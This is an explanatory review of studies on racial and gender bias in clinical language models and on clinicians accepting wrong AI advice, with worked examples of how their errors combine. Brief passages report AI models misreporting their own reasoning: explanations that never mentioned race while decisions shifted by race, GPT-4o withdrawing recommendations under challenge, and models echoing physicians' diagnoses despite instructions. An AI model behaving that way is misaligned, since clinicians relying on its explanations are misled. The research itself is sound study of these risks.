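Some clinical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, which is meant to help them correct one another's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether discussion also removes bias, using 120 real emergency cases and five models that can run on a hospital's own computers. Before any discussion, five copies of a model answered separately, and the researchers took the middle answer as one reading. The table covers 1,440 pairs of readings per model, each comparing the Black and White versions of one case.

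| Model | Triage level changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Noise should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. For Qwen3, 80 changes favoured the Black version and 25 favoured the White version, a difference of 55, or about 4% of all pairs.

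The copies then discussed each case in one of four arrangements. In the first three, each copy could read the answers of all the others, of its two neighbours in a ring, or of only the copy before it in a chain. In the fourth, a central copy exchanged answers with the rest. After two rounds, a final step combined the five answers into one decision. Five models, four arrangements and three repeats made 60 team runs. Black patients' triage was on average more urgent in 57 of these runs and equally urgent in the other three.

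The average gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level depending on the model and arrangement. A gap of 0.05 would arise, for example, if a model placed five in every 100 Black patients one level higher than it would have placed them as White patients, and the other 95 at the same level. All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they are not independent, and a few sensitive cases could account for much of the gap. The agreement between five models from different developers is stronger evidence than the number of runs.

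The copies shared the gap, so discussion didn't remove it. Four copies can outvote one that misreads a case, but when most copies lean toward the same answer, discussion leads the rest to adopt it, as happened with the fever patient. Every model had at least one arrangement in which the team's gap was at least as large as the gap in its first answers, but no arrangement was the worst for all five models.

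The models were almost equally accurate for Black and White patients. For 60 of the cases, the researchers could compare the models' answers with the triage level in the hospital's records. Single copies of a model matched it only 35% to 44% of the time and were wrong by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. In every combination of model and arrangement, the average error differed by less than 0.05 of a level between the Black and White versions of the cases. A hospital that checked only for an accuracy gap would therefore have missed the difference in urgency. Other tests have found unequal accuracy. In a test of 12 models cited by Young and Matthews, accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

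### Why telling the models to be fair failed

Wang and colleagues first tried to correct the bias at the final step by telling the model to base its decision only on the clinical facts. Separately, they tried removing every mention of race from the text it read at that step. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level, and some gaps grew. The earlier answers already differed by the patient's race. In the fever case, the final step received five votes for level 2 in the Black version and five votes for level 3 in the White version. Each set of votes looks reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the two.

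The researchers then warned every copy from the start that language models can rely on stereotypes. The warning widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement. They did not establish why, but it may have drawn attention to race and led the models to overcompensate, as some doctors may have done with Black actors in the cancer pain experiment.

Wang and colleagues reran one arrangement with Qwen3 and Mistral and asked the models to explain their decisions. The final triage level differed between the Black and White versions of a case in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

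Giving the team several versions of the patient worked better. Four copies of the model each received a different description of the patient, as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a fifth received no description. The final step used their answers and a text without race. The patient's actual race cannot affect the decision, because the team receives the same five versions of every patient.

The researchers also tested whether the copies would resolve their differences. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the gap between the copies given the Black patient and the White patient shrank by 67% to 94%. In one case, the copies given the Black and Asian patients started at level 3 and the other three at level 4, but all five finished at level 3. In the chain, where no copy saw all the answers, the gap persisted in two models and widened in three.

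Leaving race out of the case for every copy is a simpler fix that also removes the gap, with about the same accuracy. Pooling might be more useful when a name or neighbourhood suggests the patient's race and is hard to remove, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

### Pain relief and the patient's gender

For pain, Young and Matthews found almost no effect of race. In November 2026 they gave 17 models six cases of acute pain, and gave most of the models another 50 cases written by a clinician. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the text either stated the patient's race and gender or implied them through a name. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the 50 clinician-written cases, pain ratings differed from those for a White man by at most about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

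Six comparisons were statistically significant when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons within each model separately, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, it offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The opioid results are less certain than the pain ratings because more than half of the model set-ups tested on the clinician-written cases offered an opioid to nearly every White man, which left little room to offer one more often to other patients.

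When the text stated race, Black patients' pain ratings were slightly higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 set-ups, typically by 0.03 points. The triage study also found a very small effect in this direction. The choice of model mattered far more. One model recommended the higher opioid dose for a White man in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

Patel, writing in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, describes a larger test that found a clearer effect, using 3.4 million answers from 10 models on 1,000 cases of acute pain. The models recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, yet also rated them at high risk of addiction. They gave low-income and unemployed patients raised risk scores too, but recommended opioids for them less often.

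The evidence on gender is less consistent. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews tested triage on 9,346 pairs of cases, changing the patient's gender and first name together. Across five commercial models, 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions changed. Some of these changes are noise, since in another study they cite, six models changed 2.5% to 23.7% of their decisions when researchers repeated the request. A rate near 10% could therefore be mostly chance, but one above 40% is much harder to explain that way. The rates combine changes in both directions, so they do not show whether women or men received more urgent care. The researchers also ran versions that changed only the gender (Keisha as a woman or a man) or only the name (Keisha or Aaliyah) to separate the two effects.

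*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews found no consistent difference between men and women in pain ratings. Wang and colleagues found no consistent difference between men and women in Qwen3's separate answers or in its teams' final decisions. In one team arrangement, a tilt towards more scans for men appeared during discussion, but it rested on ten cases and had disappeared by the final decision.

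The commercial models in the 2026 pain study were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller and cheaper than their developers' leading models. None of the tests described here includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may behave differently, given the large differences between models.

### More care from the model, less from the clinician

Many of these shifts are the opposite of clinician bias. US emergency staff gave Black children with appendicitis fewer opioids, and clinicians in the 2021 chest pain experiment chose the unsafe plan more often for a Black woman than for a White man. The models in the triage studies gave Black patients slightly more urgent care than White patients with the same symptoms.

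The reason is unclear. When Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 of its mental-health recommendations, it often replied that groups such as LGBTQIA+ and homeless patients are more vulnerable and that health care overlooks their needs. Research on disparities often makes the same point and may be in the models' training data. But a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of what produced it, and GPT-4o withdrew 24 of the 40 recommendations when challenged.

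The direction of the bias also depends on the decision and on how the text describes the patient. The Mount Sinai models recommended fewer advanced tests for people on low incomes. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (2024), GPT-3.5 tended to predict more severe disease for Black patients in some cases. Young and Matthews cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted longer hospital stays and higher costs for White patients. They also cite a triage test in which homelessness, substance use and a psychiatric history led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but race did not.

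Suppose a model does push Black patients towards more urgent care, in a hospital where nurses give 100 of 1,000 Black patients too low an urgency level and place the other 900 correctly. The model's advice moves 40 patients up one level, about the size of shift that Wang and colleagues found. If all 40 are among the 100 whom the nurses had underestimated, the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 940. If the model chooses the 40 without regard to need, only about four will have needed the change. The other 36 will be over-treated because their level is now too high, and the number of correct decisions will fall to about 868. The average shift is the same in both cases.

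Results from the 60 cases with a recorded triage level suggest that real models fall between these extremes. Four of the five models had slightly lower average error for the Black versions. These four mostly erred by assigning too little urgency, so rating the Black versions as more urgent often brought them closer to the recorded level. Phi-4, which assigned too much urgency more often than the others, had slightly higher error for the Black versions. However, hospital staff set the recorded levels, so if they had underestimated the urgency of some Black patients' cases, a correct upgrade would count as an error.

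Wang and colleagues argue that extra urgency based on race is harmful even when it favours a disadvantaged group. It can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions, and in a crowded department it makes other patients wait longer. Their objection is strongest when the model adds urgency regardless of need, and weaker when the extra urgency corrects a real mistake. Even then, it would be better to correct the mistake for every patient, because the models also gave many White patients too little urgency.

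A model can also recommend more care of the wrong kind. Clinicians sometimes attribute a woman's heart attack to anxiety, and a model that recommends a mental-health assessment could reinforce that mistake. US clinicians already diagnose Black patients with schizophrenia more often than White patients, and sending more Black patients for psychiatric assessment without a medical reason would create more opportunities for over-diagnosis.

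Real records can differ by race in more than one word. In the Chicago notes, the use of negative descriptions such as "noncompliant" also differed. Young and Matthews cite a triage test in which stigmatising language pushed models towards less aggressive treatment, with stronger language having a larger effect. A model could therefore recommend slightly more care for a patient because his record lists him as Black, and less because of how a clinician described him. A counterfactual test that changes only his race would detect the first effect but miss the second, because "noncompliant" would appear in both versions.

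No clinician in these tests made a decision with a model's advice. Physicians reviewed some of the cases, and three of them answered the cases in the 2023 GPT-4 study on their own. In a hospital, a nurse would decide whether to accept the 40 upgrades in the example above, and she might accept only those for patients who already looked ill to her.

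## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

An AI's mistakes reach the patient only if the clinician accepts them. To measure how often that happens, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, along with advice that is right for some cases and wrong for others. The best experiments also include cases without advice, because clinicians would have made some of the same mistakes on their own.

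### X-ray models biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, with the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were causes. They assessed the first two cases without AI and the next six with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the rating.

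One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another linked excess weight to heart failure.

Clinicians judged correctly 73.0% of the time alone, 75.9% with the accurate model and 61.7% with a biased model. Guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, so the biased advice removed about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing. This 11.3-point drop was about four times as large as the 2.9-point gain from the accurate model.

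Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison between working alone and working with AI. Neither can easily explain the 14-point difference between the accurate and biased models, because both models appeared in the same block of six cases.

The heatmaps should have made the bias visible, because they highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density for the age-based model and fat tissue for the weight-based model. Yet when clinicians saw heatmaps with the biased advice, they were right 63.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than without the heatmaps. The plausible range for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have reversed more than half of the accuracy loss caused by the biased advice, or none of it.

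The study did not test bias by race or gender, though Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gave a hypothetical example of a model that had learned to underestimate women's risk of heart failure. Clinicians might be more suspicious of a model that relied on sex than of one that relied on age, or they might not notice that it did. A rule that finds pneumonia in everyone over 80 is also cruder than the biases models usually learn from records. A subtler bias would produce wrong advice less often but be harder for clinicians to spot.

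### Mammograms with a simulated AI

Radiologists' accuracy fell much further in an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

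The first two columns of figures in the table are the experiment's results. The last two, calculated from those results, show what overall accuracy would be if 30% or 5% of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, 30% wrong | Overall, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
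| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

The least experienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow an AI suggestion that was too high. In a screening clinic, that could mean calling healthy women back for more tests.

Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI, so the falls do not measure the harm done by wrong suggestions. For example, if the least experienced group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without AI, right suggestions raised that figure by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

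Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. As the last column of the table shows, wrong suggestions would do much less damage overall at a 5% error rate if radiologists responded to each one in the same way. But they might respond differently, because frequent errors give them more chances to learn that the system is unreliable, while a rare error may catch them off guard. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how many patients this would affect in practice.

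Tests of real systems have found a net benefit. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* also found that readers were more accurate with an approved system than without.

Even so, radiologists can make omission errors, missing cancers with AI that they would have found without it. In an experiment summarised in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Adnan Taib and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 examinations with and without AI. The typical reader found 39% of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, compared with 71% when reading without AI. The readers saw the same images both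 times, so the difficulty of the cancers cannot explain the drop.

*Automation bias in action* (2026) reports that readers' eyes settled on points in these images slightly less often with AI, at 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Detection fell much more than that, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than would occur in a clinic.

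### Language models that are sometimes wrong

Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it again. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

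Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group that received a mix of altered and unaltered ones. If the two groups did equally well where the advice was unaltered, accuracy on the three altered cases must have been only about 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Training didn't make these doctors immune to wrong advice, but the trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether training helped.

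Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a more lifelike situation, in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

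When doctors worked alone, the assistant still ran hidden in the background, so the researchers could measure how often doctors would make its mistakes without its help. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 points of the 55.8%, and that difference was not statistically significant. Counting every match as automation bias would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

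The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o, so they should give wrong advice less often. But a doctor who has seen a model succeed hundreds of times may check its advice less.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that uses a simpler kind of language model to underline possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggest a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, two with the software and two without. They were right in 20 of 32 decisions (62.5%) when the software was correct, 4 of 10 (40.0%) when it was wrong, and 28 of 42 (66.7%) without it.

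The 40.0% comes from only ten decisions, so one different answer would have changed it by ten percentage points. The wrong suggestions concerned just two children. In one child's records, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and four of the six participants who used it got the case wrong. But three of the six who read the records without it also got the case wrong, so the software can't be the only reason participants overlooked the sentence.

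### Ignoring correct advice

Clinicians also harm patients when they reject good advice, but this is harder to notice because the resulting mistake looks like an ordinary human one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult cases. According to Sánchez, the typical score was only 76% with GPT-4, compared with 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

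Clinicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and they may also have asked poor questions and never received the best advice. Goh and colleagues did not measure which happened, so the trial is weaker evidence that clinicians ignored advice than it appears from the scores.

The mammography and autism experiments give a more direct measure. When the software's suggestion was right, a clinician who gave a different answer had rejected good advice. The table shows how often clinicians agreed with right and wrong advice. The radiologists' figures for wrong advice are upper limits, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and still choose another wrong one.

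| Clinicians | Agreed with correct advice | Agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | 80% | at most 80% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 82% | at most 55% |
| Autism study, still in training | 69% (11 of 16) | 100% (4 of 4) |
| Autism study, training complete | 56% (9 of 16) | 33% (2 of 6) |

Radiologists at every level of experience rejected nearly one in five correct suggestions. The most experienced accepted correct suggestions about as often as the least experienced but accepted fewer wrong ones, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. In the autism study, the fully trained clinicians agreed less with both correct and wrong advice. They resisted the software's errors but also overrode it in 7 of the 16 decisions where it was right. These numbers are very small, but they fit a wider pattern. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters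 of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override a program even after learning that it is more accurate. It also reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

A warning that makes clinicians more sceptical of all AI advice would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Clinicians need help judging which suggestions to trust.

### Who answers first

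One proposal is that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this order against the reverse among 70 physicians. They used the same cases as Goh and colleagues, with a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians pasted the whole case into the system, so they no longer needed skill at writing prompts to get a good answer. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, while the other answered first and could then revise. The system also compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticised both.

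Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The overall difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

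Both groups did better with AI than the physicians in the 2024 trial, which suggests that how physicians use a model can matter as much as access to it. But the new design may not explain the whole difference, because these physicians also had more experience with the technology. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Among physicians who answered first, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 8%. This kind of harm is visible because the first answer records what the physician would have done alone. Answering first may also make physicians less willing to change their minds when the AI is right. Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their trial can't show which order protects better against bad advice. When a model is usually right, an order that makes its opinion more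 persuasive will tend to score well.

The order also affected the AI's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system together with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first, even though the system had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A doctor who wrongly suspects anxiety in a woman with chest pain could therefore receive what looks like independent confirmation. A safer design would withhold the doctor's opinion from the model until both had answered.

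### Experience, time pressure, confidence and explanations

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. The second finding would partly explain the first, since experts can check a suggestion faster.

Evidence on time pressure is less direct. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that link time pressure to automation bias, but the experiments described here did not compare hurried with unhurried clinicians. The doctors in Pakistan had over twelve minutes per case, longer than many emergency clinicians have, so that experiment may understate how often doctors accept wrong advice on a busy shift.

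Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether AI advice is wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants in the autism study rated their confidence at 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. They were somewhat more confident with the software than without it (1.33 versus 1.09), but no more accurate. A hospital that asked staff to seek a second opinion only when they felt unsure would miss many of these errors.

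The evidence that explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes is weak, although they are often proposed for that purpose. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct. If explanations only make clinicians agree more often, they will raise accuracy in such a test but lower it when the advice is wrong. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an experiment in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

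Sánchez notes that many explanations are also approximations that a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction, so they may not show how the model reached it. The heatmaps in the respiratory study pointed to the wrong parts of the X-ray, and clinicians still followed the advice. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output instead and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

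Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Some of what looks like excessive trust in machines may therefore be because people find it hard to reject any plausible second opinion.

### One rate for every patient

These experiments estimate how often clinicians accept good and bad advice, but most report a single rate for all patients, which can hide selective adherence. Suppose clinicians accept a wrong suggestion of "anxiety" for 75% of women and 45% of men with the same chest pain. If the experiment has equal numbers of women and men, the reported rate will be 60%, which doesn't show that women bear more of the harm.

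The respiratory study biased its models by age and weight, and nearly all mammography patients are women. Leroy and colleagues chose records of both boys and girls, but gave the children gender-neutral names and did not report accuracy by gender. Ten decisions with wrong advice would have been far too few to compare accuracy between boys and girls. An experiment would need nearly 400 independent decisions with wrong advice for each patient group to reliably detect a difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 50%. The trial in Pakistan had at most 66 in total. A few experiments, including those by Groh and colleagues (2024) and Goh and colleagues (2025), have compared clinicians' use of AI across patients who differ in skin tone, or in race and gender.

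## How a clinician's error and an AI's error combine

Whether an AI narrows or widens the gap in care between patient groups depends on which patients the clinician and the AI each get wrong, and on what the clinician does when the AI's diagnosis differs from their own. An AI can therefore narrow the gap even if it is less accurate for one group, and can widen it even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

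Advice can help only when the AI is right and the clinician would have been wrong. It can do harm only when the clinician would have been right and the AI is wrong. Let *s* be how often good advice replaces a wrong answer, and *t* how often bad advice replaces a right one. Then, for each patient group:

**final accuracy = P(both right) + s × P(only the AI right) + (1 − t) × P(only the clinician right)**

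Here P means the share of the group's patients, and the clinician is "right" if the answer they would have given alone is correct. The formula assumes that nothing changes when both the clinician and the AI are wrong. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no decision, where two wrong answers must be the same. With many possible diagnoses, a clinician who sees a different wrong answer might think again and find the correct one.

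### An unequal AI that narrows the gap

In this invented example, clinicians alone are right for 80% of group A and 70% of group B. The AI is right for 85% and 75%, which is the same 10-point gap. Clinicians accept good advice 60% of the time (s = 0.6), and bad advice misleads them 20% of the time (t = 0.2). Within each group, the errors are independent, so the AI is as likely to fail on patients whom clinicians misjudge as on the others.

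| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Only the AI right | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| Only the clinician right | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| Both wrong | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| **Final accuracy** | **87.8%** | **80.0%** |

For group B, the sum is 52.5 + 0.6 × 22.5 + 0.8 × 17.5 = 80.0. The gap falls from 10 points to 7.8, even though the AI also performs unequally across the groups.

Subtracting the clinicians' own accuracy from the formula shows why. This leaves s × P(only the AI right) − t × P(only the clinician right), which is the share of cases where the advice corrects a mistake minus the share where it causes one. This *net correction* is 7.8 percentage points for group A and 10.0 for group B. It is larger for group B because clinicians make more mistakes with that group, so the AI has more to correct.

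*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) makes the same general point, that an unfair algorithm need not leave people worse off than human decisions alone. It cites a simulation in which combining risk scores with judges' decisions lowered racial disparities compared with judges deciding alone.

For the gap to narrow, clinicians must also be able to tell good advice from bad. If they switched equally often for both, each group would gain the same amount and the gap would stay at 10 points. The next table changes other parts of the example, but Group A's final accuracy is 87.8% in every row.

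| Change to the example | Group B's final accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 7.8 points |
| Clinician and AI are both wrong for 20% of group B | 75.0% | 12.8 points |
| AI is right for 85% of both groups | 83.2% | 4.6 points |
| AI is right for 85% of both groups, but s is 0.3 for group B | about 75.5% | about 12.3 points |

Two of these changes push the gap above the original 10 points, which is compounding.

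### When the AI misses the same patients

In the second row, clinicians are still right for 70% of group B and the AI for 75%. But of the 30 patients in every 100 that clinicians get wrong, the AI now also gets 20 wrong, so it can correct at most 10 instead of 22.5. Group B still gains 5 points, but group A gains 7.8. With the other numbers unchanged, the gap between the groups grows whenever clinician and AI are both wrong for more than 13% of group B.

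A model can share clinicians' errors because it was trained on records in which they had already missed these patients' diagnoses, or because it uses the same incomplete notes. When the model's output then matches the doctor's diagnosis, it looks like a second opinion but adds very little evidence.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors overlap. They compared 40,762 answers from physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. The correct diagnosis was missing from the best model's list in 34% of cases and from physicians' lists in 49%. If the errors had been independent, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases. The published figures imply that both missed it in about 24%.

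Some overlap is unavoidable because some cases are hard for both physicians and models. Still, physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30% of the cases that this model missed, and combining a physician's answers with a model's gave better results than either alone. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second model may be a weaker check on the first than a physician would be. The five models are now old, and the study combined separate answers by a formula instead of showing physicians the models' advice. Overlap widens a gap between patient groups only if it is larger for the group that clinicians already serve worse. Zöller and colleagues did not compare groups, so their data cannot show whether it is.

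Prompting doesn't reliably make a model's errors more independent of people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models made positively correlated errors in forecasting and in predicting study results. The errors stayed positively correlated in nearly every case when the researchers told models to anticipate and correct human mistakes, argue against the human view or rely on different information.

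### When clinicians follow the advice for one group only

The last row of the table shows selective adherence. The AI is right for 85% of both groups, and if clinicians treated its advice the same way in both, the gap would fall to 4.6 points. But they accept good advice for only 30% of the group B patients who need it, compared with 60% in group A, and the gap grows to about 12.3 points. With these numbers, the gap grows whenever *s* for group B is below about 0.39.

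This could happen if a doctor pictures the typical heart attack patient as a middle-aged man. When the software suggests a heart attack in a patient the doctor had thought healthy, the doctor finds it plausible for a man and orders a troponin test, but thinks it is a false alarm for a woman. Bad advice can have a similar effect if clinicians accept it more readily for one group. If *t* were 0.8 for group B and *s* were 0.6 for both groups, the gap would be 10.9 points.

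An audit of the software alone would find nothing wrong in any of these cases. Making the software more accurate would not necessarily narrow the gap, either. Suppose the AI's accuracy improves from 85% to 95% for both groups, but clinicians still accept its good advice half as often for group B as for group A. Final accuracy rises to 90.6% for group A and about 77.9% for group B, but the gap grows slightly, to about 12.8 points.

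That matters because AI is increasingly right where people are wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorted test questions into the same four cells as the formula. On most of its datasets, which cover general knowledge and reasoning, questions only the AI got right far outnumbered those only people got right. If the pattern is similar in medicine, clinicians' reasons for rejecting good advice would matter more than their ability to catch bad advice.

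Experiments on public-sector decisions have found selective adherence in some groups of participants but not in others. Clinicians may therefore show it too, but how much they do so in any particular clinic has to be measured.

### Advice that leaves the clinician's belief alone

Developers sometimes leave sex or race out of a model to make it fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically that this can make the final decisions less fair when a biased person makes them.

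Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor believes a certain kind of chest pain carries a 12% risk of a heart attack in men and 4% in women, when the true figure is 10% for both. A tool that ignores sex reports 10%. The doctor had expected an average of 8%, so she raises both estimates by two points, to 14% and 6%. Her estimates are now right on average, but they still differ by eight points because the tool's single figure contains no information about the difference between men and women. A tool that reported 10% for each sex separately would directly contradict her belief.

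Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people estimated test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education, and the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants predicted higher scores for men on average, although women actually scored higher. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the predicted difference was indistinguishable from zero. Participants did not rate women below men with similar profiles, so they seemed mainly to misunderstand how education and age related to scores in each gender.

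The experiment was not medical, and its results were preliminary. The argument also holds only if the separate figures for men and women are correct. If the tool had learned from records in which doctors missed women's heart attacks, it might give 10% for men and 7% for women, and the doctor would take this as support for what she already believed.

### Today's decisions as tomorrow's labels

The formula describes a single round of decisions. Hospitals record those decisions, and developers may use the records to train the next version of the model. Ueda and colleagues describe this *feedback loop*, in which clinicians accept the model's wrong advice and the next version learns the same mistake from the records.

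Suppose 100 women come to a hospital with heart attacks each year, and nausea is the main symptom in 40 of them. Without AI, doctors recognise all of the other 60 heart attacks but only 10 of these 40. A model trained on their records learns that nausea rarely means a heart attack, and it advises against the diagnosis in all 40 cases. If this advice misleads doctors in 2 of the 10 cases they would have got right, they recognise only 8 of the 40, and the next version of the model is trained on records that miss two more heart attacks a year.

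How much damage a feedback loop can do depends heavily on whether people absorb the model's bias. If the doctors' own judgement stays the same, they would still recognise 10 of the 40 each year, the model would still change their minds about 2, and the number found would stay at 8. But if they also absorb the model's view, they would recognise only 8 on their own the next year, then change their minds about a fifth of those. After five rounds of this, they would find about 3.

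Good advice can corrupt the records too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of software that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the fall never happens, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining on such data can remove the useful signal from the model. If staff acted on the warnings more promptly for men, more of the men's warnings would look false, and the retrained model could underestimate risk in men because they had received better care.

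*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that a predicted prognosis may influence treatment in a way that makes that prognosis more likely to come true. For instance, if a model gives a patient little chance of survival and doctors therefore withhold intensive treatment, the patient's death will count as a correct prediction.

These are mostly arguments about what could happen. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that researchers had seen bias-amplifying loops in predictive policing but not yet in health care, and the sepsis case is hypothetical. Hospitals can't avoid the problem by never retraining their models, because feedback from patient outcomes is critical to improving later models, according to *MLHOps* (2023), even though retraining can also amplify errors and increase false positives.

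### Bias that remains after the AI is gone

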